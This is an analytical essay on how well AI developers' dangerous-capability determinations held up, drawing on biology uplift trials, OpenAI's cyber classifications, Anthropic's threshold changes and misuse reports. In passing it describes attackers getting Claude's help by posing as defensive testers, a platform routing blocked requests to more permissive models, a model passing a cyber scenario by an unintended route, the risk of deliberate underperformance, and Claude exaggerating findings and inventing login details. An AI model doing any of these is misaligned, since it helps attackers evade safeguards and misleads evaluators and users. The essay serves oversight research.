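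DNA assembly was the only task that the AI group completed less often. The models frequently suggested wrong sequences and reagents. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the right ones at about the same rate. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. The effect may therefore have been small partly because of how people used the models.

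### What the trial could have missed

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. With a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the number of people needed in each group for 90 per cent power is roughly

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with AI. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 and 40.4 per cent. Those rates give an *n* of 72, close to the 75 they planned for.

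The tasks were much harder than expected, and only 6.6 per cent of the internet group completed the core ones. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the rate would have risen to about 12.3 per cent, and detecting that increase reliably would have taken nearly 440 people in each group. Hong and colleagues estimate that their trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. If AI had tripled the odds, the trial would still have missed the effect about one time in four.

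The same problem appears in the number of participants who succeeded. Five succeeded in the internet group, so the AI group needed at least 13 successes for a significant result on the test that Hong and colleagues used. With 12, the AI group's success rate would have been nearly 16 per cent, more than double the internet group's, and the paper would still have reported no significant difference.

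The trial does rule out very large effects. Its 95 per cent interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. Before the results came out, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to succeed, a gain of 15 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that the forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The 2025 trial makes an uplift of that size very unlikely for the models it covered.

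Eight weeks may also have been too short. If a model cut the time a novice needs from a year to four months, almost everyone in both groups would still have failed by the end of the trial. The AI group's faster progress through the steps is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that more of them would have finished with more time.

### A clear gain on written tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, reported a very different result. Novices answered questions and did computer-based work from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Access to AI raised average accuracy roughly 3.4-fold, from about 5 to over 17 per cent. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that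 figure is an odds ratio (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7 per cent with AI and 5.1 per cent without it, while expert virologists scored 22.2 per cent. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

This trial has weaknesses that the laboratory one does not. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, alternately with and without AI, and 47 people with programming experience did the longer computer tasks. So although there were many answers, most of the benchmarks depended on the same ten people. Still, a gain this large is hard to explain by chance.

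The outcomes probably differed mainly because the benchmarks asked for written answers, which language models produce. The benchmarks also supplied well-phrased questions that a novice could give to the model word for word. In the laboratory, a novice whose cells are dying has to notice the problem and describe it before a model can help. The models often did better on the benchmarks alone than novices did with their help, so in many cases a participant would have scored higher by copying the model's answer, which doesn't help in the same way with laboratory work.

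Success in the laboratory also required completing all three core tasks, whereas a written test gives credit for each question separately. A participant who completed two tasks with help but got stuck on the third therefore did not succeed.

Zhang and colleagues found no gain on one benchmark, a long virology design task, where novices scored 58.2 per cent without AI and 53.4 per cent with it. They suspected this was because everyone had received the key scientific paper. If they are right, much of the benefit on other tasks came from finding the relevant information, and AI helps people less when they already have it. But they accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, and some models refused to help, so the result is weak evidence either way.

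Anthropic's trial on planning how to acquire a biological weapon also measured written work. Participants, in groups of eight to ten, each had up to two days to write a plan. Anthropic reports average scores of 25 per cent with the internet alone, 42 per cent with Sonnet 4 and 63 per cent with Opus 4. Despite the higher scores with AI, every plan contained critical failures, including those written with Opus 4.

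### The below-threshold determinations of 2025

In the first half of 2025, developers placed o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4 below their biological thresholds. The laboratory trial is unusually relevant to the determination on o3. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it meaningfully helps novices compared with the tools of 2021, and the internet group, with AI blocked, had roughly those tools. The absence of classifiers also makes a weak result less likely to reflect safeguards.

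Participants could use all the models together. If they got no large benefit from o3, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro combined, they probably would not have got one from any one of them alone. A positive result would have been harder to interpret, because nobody could have told which model was responsible.

Whether the trial shows that the determinations were right depends on how much help counts as meaningful, which OpenAI did not quantify. If a model has to triple a novice's chance of success, the determinations look right but poorly supported, because the trial's interval excludes an effect that large. The trial does not settle whether they were right if doubling the chance is enough.

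The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. It supplied the laboratory and materials, used simplified tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into a complete project. A novice who can't finish these tasks is unlikely to complete the longer process of making a weapon in the same time. But a real attacker could work for longer, recruit helpers and practise using the models, none of which the trial allowed. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

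One argument for the determinations was that novices can't get expert-level answers from a chatbot. The written trial weakens this argument, because novices got such answers on many questions. The laboratory trial supports the remaining argument, that good answers from the models of mid-2025 were not enough to get a novice through laboratory work.

### Were the precautionary determinations false alarms?

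In May 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4 with its heavier safeguards as a precaution, saying it had not determined whether the model required them. OpenAI made a similar decision in July for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes it as part of the same family as o3. OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

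The case for calling Opus 4 a false alarm is fairly good. It was available throughout the laboratory trial, and people with access to it and competing models completed the core tasks no more often than people without access. The participants were also much like the people Anthropic's threshold describes, who have basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic's baseline was the tools available in 2023, which already included chatbots, so the uplift that mattered for its threshold was probably smaller than the uplift over an internet without AI.

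Anthropic had claimed only that it could not rule the capability out, so a later trial that finds little uplift doesn't make that claim false. The claim would have been mistaken if the evidence available in May 2025 had been enough to exclude the capability, and the company's planning trial shows why it was not. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that five times would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, just under the lower cutoff, but the two scores behind that ratio each had a margin of 13 points. With both margins at their extremes, which somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, the true ratio could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3.

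The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives a range from 0.8 to 4.4, which also crosses the lower cutoff. Anthropic had tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one it released. The planning trial alone therefore did not rule out the capability for Sonnet 4 either, and Anthropic had to rely on other tests to place the model below the threshold. Experts from the consulting firm Deloitte had found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process, while Sonnet 4's improvements were too small to matter.

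Even if Anthropic had had the laboratory trial's results in May, they would not have settled whether Opus 4 was below the threshold, because the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. Experts had also forecast that the AI group would succeed more than twice as often as the internet group, so caution seems a reasonable response to what people knew in 2025. Opus 4 was probably below the threshold, but Anthropic was still justified in saying that it could not be sure.

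This defence is limited because developers can say they cannot rule out a capability for almost any strong model. The claim is informative only if a developer applies it consistently and says what would change its mind. Anthropic partly did this when it said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold, but it did not say what result would be enough to conclude that.

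OpenAI's consistency is more doubtful. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside commentary, notes that ChatGPT Agent performed similarly to o3 on OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, a news report, says that it appeared riskier than earlier models on certain tests. Yet OpenAI stated in April that o3 was below High, and three months later it would not say the same of ChatGPT Agent, a related system with more tools. The extra tools might explain the change, but OpenAI may also have started demanding stronger evidence before clearing a model. If it had applied the July standard in April, it might have treated o3 as High too.

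Hong and colleagues do not list ChatGPT agent among their models, so the trial provides only indirect evidence about it, through o3. The evidence that ChatGPT agent was a false alarm is therefore weaker, and whether it reached the threshold is unresolved. OpenAI used the same wording about "definitive evidence" for GPT-5, its next major model. GPT-5 was in the trial, but participants had access to it too briefly for the trial to show much about it.

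How much harm a false alarm does also depends on how the developer responds. Anthropic released Opus 4 anyway, with new filters that it acknowledged might sometimes block legitimate questions, but it could test and refine them before it was sure it needed them. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, argues in an essay for METR (2026) that developers should work this way, because safeguards take months to build and developers who waited for a trial to find dangerous uplift would start too late.

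### Trials take longer than release cycles

The laboratory trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026, ten months after OpenAI released o3 and nearly nine after Anthropic released Opus 4. By Righetti's count, developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. A company that releases a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it can't wait for this kind of evidence.

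Staff time is a bigger obstacle than money. Righetti puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, but the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model costs little once the organisers have recruited participants. However, testing the several hundred participants needed to detect a doubling would take much more laboratory time unless the tasks were easier.

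Righetti proposes running a large trial about twice a year and using it to check the faster benchmarks that developers run on each model. If the trial showed that novices gained a lot from a model that had passed them, the developer could tighten its safeguards. METR's proposal depends on the company being able to restrict a model after release, for example by adding filters to a model that runs on its own servers. This isn't possible with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The proposal also involves some months of extra risk, which is tolerable only if serious misuse in that time is unlikely.

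A trial's result also becomes less reassuring over time. The 2025 result is good evidence about o3 and its contemporaries, but it gives little reason to think that the models of late 2026 help novices no more than those did. People may also have become better at using the older models, and developers have built specialised biology tools that make fewer of the errors that held participants back. If a trial today found that the same models gave a large benefit with those tools, the 2025 determinations could have been right when they were made but outdated since.

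### Novices and skilled users

The trial provides very little evidence about people who already know biology. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI on cell growth, but all of their participants were beginners. Comparing someone with no laboratory experience to someone with a week of it does not show how much AI would help a professional virologist.

Experts might get more uplift than novices because they can ask more precise questions, recognise a wrong sequence and ignore bad advice. Novices lost much of the models' benefit because they couldn't do these things. But experts can already do much of what a model explains, so they might get less uplift. The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that expert uplift matters more for the worst risks and will come first, so novice trials measure the wrong thing. That is a reasonable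 criticism of using the trial to judge biological risk as a whole, but it is less relevant to thresholds about novices, such as OpenAI's High level.

The trial neither confirms nor contradicts the findings for the higher thresholds, which concern novel weapons. METR's essay explains that trials with experts will be harder to run because there are fewer experts to recruit and the work itself could be dangerous, so it needs closer oversight. The organisers would also have to decide what counts as success at designing something new, whereas Hong and colleagues could check their participants' samples against a known answer.

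## What later models reveal about earlier determinations

Trials with people take most of a year, while a developer's next model may arrive within weeks, so the new model's results are often the first new evidence about an earlier determination. If the new model crosses the threshold, people naturally suspect that the previous one had crossed it too. OpenAI gave them reason to when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology three months after placing o3, a similar model, below that level.

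When a later model crosses a capability threshold, that does not by itself show that the developer was wrong to place the earlier model below it. If models keep improving while the threshold stays fixed, one will eventually cross it immediately after a model that fell below it, even if the developer judges every model correctly.

When a new model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold, the result is also evidence about the older model if the two are close in ability. If the new model is far above the threshold but only slightly better than the older one, the older model was probably above it as well. Running the newer tests on both models helps, because a change in the tests then can't explain the difference in scores. A developer may also revise its finding about the older model. This would be strong evidence that the original finding was wrong, since the developer has the most data and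 little reason to volunteer a mistake.

If a clearly stronger successor is still below the threshold after thorough testing, the older model was almost certainly below it too. A successor above the threshold is weaker evidence that the older model was also above it.

### OpenAI's cybersecurity classifications

In November 2025, OpenAI placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for programming, below its High threshold for cybersecurity and predicted that models would soon cross it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), dated 18 December, also placed GPT-5.2-Codex below the threshold and repeated the prediction. Seven weeks later, on 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity.

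OpenAI made this determination as a precaution. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) said that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached High, but could not rule it out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful in a post on X, calling the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

The wording of the threshold did not change between December and February, and OpenAI used the same three kinds of test: professional capture-the-flag challenges; CVE-Bench, in which the model must find and exploit real flaws in web applications; and Cyber Range, which consists of multi-step attacks on simulated networks. OpenAI considers strong results on all three necessary but not sufficient for High, so a clear failure on any one places a model below High. It placed GPT-5.2-Codex below High because the model was not consistent enough,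 reasoning that even occasional mistakes, if they form a pattern, would spoil an attack at scale. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests.

| | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Below High | Below High | Below High | Treated as High |
| Cyber Range, December's 11 scenarios | 9 solved | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Cyber Range, February's 15 scenarios | 9 solved | 7 (four not run) | 8 | 12 |
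| CVE-Bench | – | – | 87% | 90% |
| Irregular's tests: network attacks | – | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular's tests: finding and exploiting flaws | – | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular's tests: evading detection | – | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.2-Codex's Cyber Range score fell from 73 per cent in December to 53 per cent in February because OpenAI had added four scenarios, and the unchanged model failed all of them. Comparing its December score with GPT-5.3-Codex's 80 per cent in February would give a gap of 7 percentage points, but the gap was 27 points when both models were scored on the same 15 scenarios.

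GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex faced different versions of Leaked Token, one of the older scenarios. GPT-5.2-Codex solved it by a route that OpenAI did not intend. OpenAI closed that route before testing GPT-5.3-Codex, which then failed, but the February results still credit GPT-5.2-Codex with a pass. Of the other ten December scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex solved all ten, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max nine and GPT-5.2-Codex seven. GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High, therefore solved only one more of these scenarios than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI had placed below High in November.

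The new scenarios are better evidence of progress. GPT-5.3-Codex solved two of the four. In one, the model has to realise that a server is running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it works and use a flaw in it to take over the server. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses. But a model passes a scenario if it succeeds once in 16 tries, so these results don't measure consistency, which was the basis for the December verdict.

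OpenAI measures consistency with CVE-Bench. It ran each model three times on 34 challenges, so the gap between 87 and 90 per cent is about three runs out of 102. If the runs were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time. OpenAI hasn't published its cutoff, but if the cutoff was the same for both cards, GPT-5.2-Codex missed it by at most 3 points.

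Irregular, the outside security company, found no general improvement either. GPT-5.3-Codex clearly beat GPT-5.2-Codex on network attacks but did no better than GPT-5.2 Thinking in any of the three categories. Irregular ran the new model in OpenAI's coding product and the older ones in a different scaffold, which may have affected the comparison. GPT-5.2-Codex's score on network attacks differed by about 11 points from the 79 per cent it got in December, apparently because of changes in the set-up and choice of challenges. Neither Codex model solved anything in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, which is some evidence that both were below High.

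The successes on the new scenarios suggest that progress was fast, and nothing in the February results contradicts the December determination. OpenAI did not reclassify GPT-5.2-Codex and repeated that the model had lacked the necessary consistency. It found only that GPT-5.3-Codex might have High capability, so there is no confirmed case against which to judge the earlier model. Whether the December determination was correct remains unresolved. The determination would look doubtful if someone later established that GPT-5.3-Codex had High capability, because the consistency test barely separated the two models.

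### From Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's models improved much more sharply in early 2026. On 10 February, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Eight weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a "striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks".

Mowshowitz estimates that the jump to Mythos Preview equaled several release cycles of progress. Anthropic still used that jump as a reference point in August, when it wrote that an unreleased model known as Model 2 did not show one as large. On AECI, the company's composite of many benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.8 later fell exactly on the older trend line, and Mythos Preview was the outlier.

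The size of the jump varied by test. Both models took a test from Dyno Therapeutics that bears on novel weapons. The model receives a small set of measurements on RNA sequences and must predict how well other sequences will work, then design better ones. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview did best on the two measures that best distinguish between models, but that its lead over Opus 4.6 was notably smaller than its lead over Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.6 also beat both newer models on the original design score. A later release can therefore be weaker at a particular dangerous skill, so release order is a poor substitute for testing each model.

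This evidence doesn't suggest that the findings on Opus 4.6 were wrong. Anthropic also placed Mythos Preview below its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, citing the model's weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and deciding which hypotheses to pursue. If Anthropic was right, Opus 4.6 was very probably below the threshold as well. Even if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos Preview, the jump in capability between the two models was large enough that Opus 4.6 could still have been below it.

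METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier benchmark scores might have been too low. If so, that would be a reason to run newer tests on Opus 4.6, but not evidence that the model had crossed a threshold.

The jump matters more for forecasts, because a developer that estimated its remaining margin in February by extending the existing trend would have expected a model like Mythos Preview several releases later than it came.

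In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models. The new rating describes the risk from its models as of July, including newer ones. In raising it, Anthropic did not reclassify any model it had cleared earlier.

### Clearing a model by comparison

Developers also clear new models through relative assessments, in which a new model passes because it scores no higher than an earlier one the developer has already judged safe. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two versions. In the first, the new model is broadly weaker than a model judged safe without any safeguards. In the second, the new model is about as capable as a model judged safe with certain safeguards, and the developer gives it similar ones.

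The method saves much work and is sound if the comparison is fair. The Forum recommends prompting both models identically, checking that neither trained on the test questions, and ruling out refusals and deliberate underperformance as causes of a low score. The tests must also be hard enough to distinguish the models. Even then, a model with a qualitatively new ability, such as operating a computer, may need its own assessment even if it scores lower on the usual benchmarks.

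In May 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.8 relative to Mythos Preview. Because Opus 4.8 did not seem to exceed Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risk, without expert probing or uplift trials. It did no dedicated work on chemical weapons, relying instead on experts' earlier finding that Mythos Preview saved time with the literature but made errors that would lead to failure.

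Opus 4.8 scored lower than Mythos Preview on most of the tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test (47 per cent against 57.4 per cent). But it scored higher on one of five criteria in a test of evading DNA-order screening (0.457 against 0.088). It was also slightly better at predicting how well RNA sequences would work (0.786 against 0.768), where it beat the 90th percentile of human participants. Anthropic decided that these exceptions didn't change its overall assessment. That may be right, since Opus 4.8 was much weaker at designing sequences, but deciding which tests matter most takes judgment.

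When a developer clears each new model by comparing it with the previous one, a mistake about the first model can carry over to later ones. Suppose the threshold is 100 on some scale of ability. The developer tests model A with poor tools, estimates its ability at 95 and clears it, but its true ability is 104. Model B scores slightly lower than A on the same tests, so the developer clears it without a full assessment, and later clears model C because it scores slightly lower than B. The true abilities of B and C are 103 and 102. Both comparisons were accurate, but all three determinations were wrong when made because every model was above the threshold.

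The developer's record would show three findings, but they all depend on one assessment. If full assessments are wrong 10 per cent of the time, the chance that three independent ones are all wrong is 0.1 per cent. In a chain like this one, the chance that all three findings are wrong could be as high as 10 per cent.

Ability can also rise unnoticed if the developer treats small differences as ties. If each model is two points better than the last and the tests can't detect a difference that small, the developer could miss a ten-point rise over five comparisons. Comparing every new model with the one that had the full assessment would reveal the rise, but it would not correct a mistake about that first model.

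Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that showing a model is weaker than an earlier one doesn't show it is safe if the developer withheld the earlier one as too dangerous to release. In the Forum's terms, the withheld model was not safe either without safeguards or with the safeguards the newer model will have. Mowshowitz doesn't think this happened with Opus 4.8, because Anthropic held back Mythos Preview over cyberattack risks, not biological ones. He accepted the decision to skip the manual tests, but would have preferred Anthropic to run them anyway to stay in practice.

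Anthropic continued to compare models in July, when it rated Claude Opus 5's alignment risk as very low, partly because the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which already had that rating.

### When the threshold changes

Comparing Opus 4.8 with Mythos Preview was also complicated because Anthropic had just rewritten its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It cleared Mythos Preview under version 3.1 of its policy and Opus 4.8 under version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May.

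| | Version 3.1 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "significantly help threat actors" | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier |
| Whom it helps | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| What the team achieves | Making or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | The whole process from design to release, which would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
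| Possible damage | Far beyond catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic says the change clarifies what it had always meant. It believes its past arguments for placing models below the old threshold would work equally well for the new one. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic describes the change slightly differently, as a revision "to better track the threat model of concern".

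Mowshowitz thinks "revision" is the accurate word, and that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross. He argues that a shortage of top specialists is one barrier among many, and that a well-funded state might succeed with second-tier virologists. He also doubts that a model has to support the whole process to be dangerous. As he reads the new threshold, a model that removed several of the other barriers would no longer meet it. He has since called the specialist scenario a reasonable main concern, but he worries about considering only that scenario.

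He is right that the new threshold requires more help, since a model could give significant help without being able to replace a leading specialist. But in calling the new threshold "strictly harder", he overlooks the last row of the table. The old threshold required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19, while the new one includes damage on the same scale. A model that could replace a specialist only for weapons of that scale would be above the new threshold and arguably below the old one.

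A verdict under one wording therefore may not hold under the other. This matters for Opus 4.8 because Anthropic wrote that it was uncertain how much the model might speed up weapons development by people who already have the expertise. A large enough speed-up could count as significant help under version 3.1, but under version 3.3 it would count only if the model could also take a specialist's place. Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to say explicitly if Opus 4.8 had crossed the old threshold but not the new one, though his understanding was that it had not.

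Some rewording is unavoidable, because the first definition of a new kind of danger is unlikely to be the best. Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated AI research twice in 2026, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The concern is about when changes happen, as Mowshowitz expects the company to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. To rule that out, a developer could judge the first model after a change under both the old and new wordings.

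### How late a developer notices a crossing

Even with fixed wording and a full assessment of every model, a developer may be late to notice that a model has crossed a threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modelled this delay mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place all dangers on a single scale of severity and assume that a test never overstates the danger an AI system can cause. Evaluators use the highest level that any test detects as their estimate, which can therefore be too low but never too high.

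How well the tests cover each part of the scale is given by a sensitivity, *r*. If a system's true level is *y* and the threshold is at *c*, the chance that the tests reveal the crossing is

1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *c* to *y*.

If *r* is 0.5 everywhere, a model one unit past the threshold has a 39 per cent chance of being detected. The chance rises to 63 per cent at two units and 95 per cent at six. A developer can therefore run every test properly and honestly report that a model is below the threshold when it is actually above it.

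Bova and colleagues measure lag in units of AI progress and not in months. To see the effect of test intervals, suppose also that ability rises by *v* units a month and that evaluators repeat the same tests every *T* months. The average delay between the crossing and the test that reveals it is then

delay in months = 1/(*rv*) + *T*/2.

The first term is the time until the systems reach a level that the tests can detect, and the second is the average wait for the next round of testing. With *r* at 0.5, the results are:

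| | Progress of 1 unit a month | Progress of 2 units a month |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every month | 2.5 months late, 2.5 units past the threshold | 1.5 months late, 3 units past |
| Tests every six months | 5 months late, 5 units past | 4 months late, 8 units past |

Faster progress shortens the time between a system crossing a threshold and someone noticing, because systems reach a detectable level sooner. But they are also further past the threshold by then, especially if tests are rare. A developer that kept testing every six months while its rate of progress doubled would find crossings a month earlier and still be worse off.

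Frequent testing doesn't make up for missing tests. Suppose no test covers the first three units above the threshold, perhaps because every existing test is too easy. At one unit a month, this gap adds three months to the delay, so monthly tests would detect a crossing after 5.5 months on average, compared with five months for six-monthly tests without the gap.

Anthropic faced this trade-off in October 2024, when it extended the maximum interval between its full assessments from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. In the example with progress of one unit a month, the change adds 1.5 months to the average wait. To make up for that, the extra time would have to quadruple the tests' sensitivity, from 0.5 to 2.

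The single scale is the least realistic part of the model. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved more Cyber Range scenarios than GPT-5.2-Codex but did worse on capture-the-flag challenges, so the two can't be ranked on one scale. The model also leaves out false alarms by assuming that tests never exaggerate the danger, so it can't show what a developer gives up by making its tests more sensitive. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current estimate of what AI systems can do and tests for more severe dangers. Tests near the estimate track steady progress, while the more severe ones limit how far a system can get past a threshold before anyone notices.

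## Misuse reports and incidents after release

The ways criminals, spies and scientists use a model after its release can also show what it can do. Developers sometimes publish accounts of users they have caught misusing their models. In 2026, two developers and a government institute also disclosed that models had attacked real organisations during tests. These reports are more vivid than benchmark scores, but many have little bearing on what the developer had said about the model.

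### What a misuse report has to establish

A misuse report can count against a below-threshold determination only if it identifies the specific model, since the name Claude, for example, covers many. It also has to separate the model's contribution from the user's and give some reason to think the user would have done worse without the model. Finally, the result has to be something the developer had said the model could not do or help with. A report that someone got past the filters counts against claims about the model's safeguards instead.

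What the user could have done alone is usually the hardest of these to establish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) defines uplift as how much more harm someone caused with AI than they would have caused without it, in speed, scale and depth. Anthropic can observe much of the harm done with Claude, but it has to guess at the harm the user would have done without it, because it can read the user's messages but can't see what the user already knew.

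### Two attacks with Claude in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November, it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same tool in an espionage campaign against about 30 targets and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in that campaign.

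Claude Code can run several of Anthropic's models, so naming the tool doesn't identify which system card to check. In the card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the main models on offer that summer, Anthropic noted that its policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks and concluded that the models did not have catastrophically risky cyber abilities. The gap in the policy remained, and Mowshowitz found it odd that the August 2026 Risk Report still left cyberattacks out of its main threat models.

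There was therefore no below-threshold finding for the attacks to refute. They don't refute the looser conclusion about catastrophic risk either, since stealing data from a few dozen organisations is a serious crime but well short of a catastrophe. They are better evidence of a weakness in the safeguards, because the spies got Claude's help by telling it that they were doing defensive security testing.

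Several security researchers doubted the November account. Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let other defenders confirm the intrusions, and critics pointed out that attackers had long automated much of this work with ordinary tools. Anthropic itself reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details. The model's reported share of the work, 80 to 90 per cent, is also a poor measure of uplift, because a skilled team that delegates most of its work to a model may attack many more targets or may just save itself some effort.

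In its September 2026 report, Anthropic addressed part of this criticism by publishing technical indicators for several of its newer cases. The company also made a stronger claim about uplift, saying that an activist with stolen access keys, several criminals and a state spy had each run campaigns against many victims that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. In one theft of data from a software company's customers, AI agents did nearly all of the work.

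These cases would be relevant evidence if Anthropic used OpenAI's High level for cyberattack, which covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks. They would not establish whether Claude reached that level, because a comparison with the previous year does not isolate Claude's contribution. Anthropic notes that anyone can now download software that reproduces much of the setup the 2025 spies used.

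OpenAI and Google drew more modest conclusions about misuse by their own users in 2025. OpenAI wrote in October that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Google's threat analysts had reached a similar conclusion about Gemini in January, though by November they had found malware that queried language models while it ran. These findings don't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's, since the companies have different users and each chooses which cases to publish.

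### Scientists who used Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons work. The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries and did not claim that the scientists meant harm. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate.

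| Research | Model named | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | None | Filters blocked a grant application; Claude later edited research documents |
| Bird flu in mammals | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Helped with study design, data analysis and writing for several weeks |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | Opus 5 | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
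| Venoms and toxins (two cases) | None | Helped with computational design, mostly unblocked |

The bird flu case involves Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had placed below its lower biological threshold. The case is not evidence about that threshold, which concerns people with only a basic technical background, because this user was a working scientist whose group probably already had the virus.

Anthropic writes that evaluations "clearly showed" its 2025 models, such as Opus 4, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. This is compatible with its precautionary determination on Opus 4, which was about less skilled people.

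Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 helped a sophisticated user over thousands of messages. Anthropic estimates that the uplift was limited and mainly clerical, but "clerical" does not describe helping someone design a study and decide which experiments matter most very well. The estimate also relies partly on Anthropic's view that neither model can do expert-level biology. Since that view is what needs checking, the case is a weak check on the models' abilities. A virologist from outside the company could read the conversations in confidence and give a more independent opinion.

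Opus 5's grant application is more impressive because it included the main hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. Anthropic does not report how good the application was, or how long the scientist would have needed to write it without help. The filters let it through because the research was dual-use and focused on weakening the virus.

Whether such help could count against a determination depends on which version of Anthropic's higher threshold applies. The August Risk Report covered models up to, but not including, Opus 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic accepted in that report that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift, but still placed them below the reworded threshold. Help with a grant application might have been enough under the old wording, but not under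 the new one, because saving virologists some weeks of writing does not replace them.

The chikungunya case is mostly about access to models. Anthropic's filters blocked the grant application, which had reached Claude through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. In response, the platform's developers used code that Claude had largely written to send blocked questions to more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

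The filters barely affected the work on toxins, which Anthropic says was by design. They are meant to keep novices away from known weapons, and these users were professionals working on new compounds.

None of the five cases contradicts a below-threshold determination, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any does. It takes them as evidence that researchers linked to adversarial states want American models and routinely get around its controls. This matters for overall risk because a model's ability to help experts is more dangerous if researchers like these are already using it.

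### The testing incidents of July 2026

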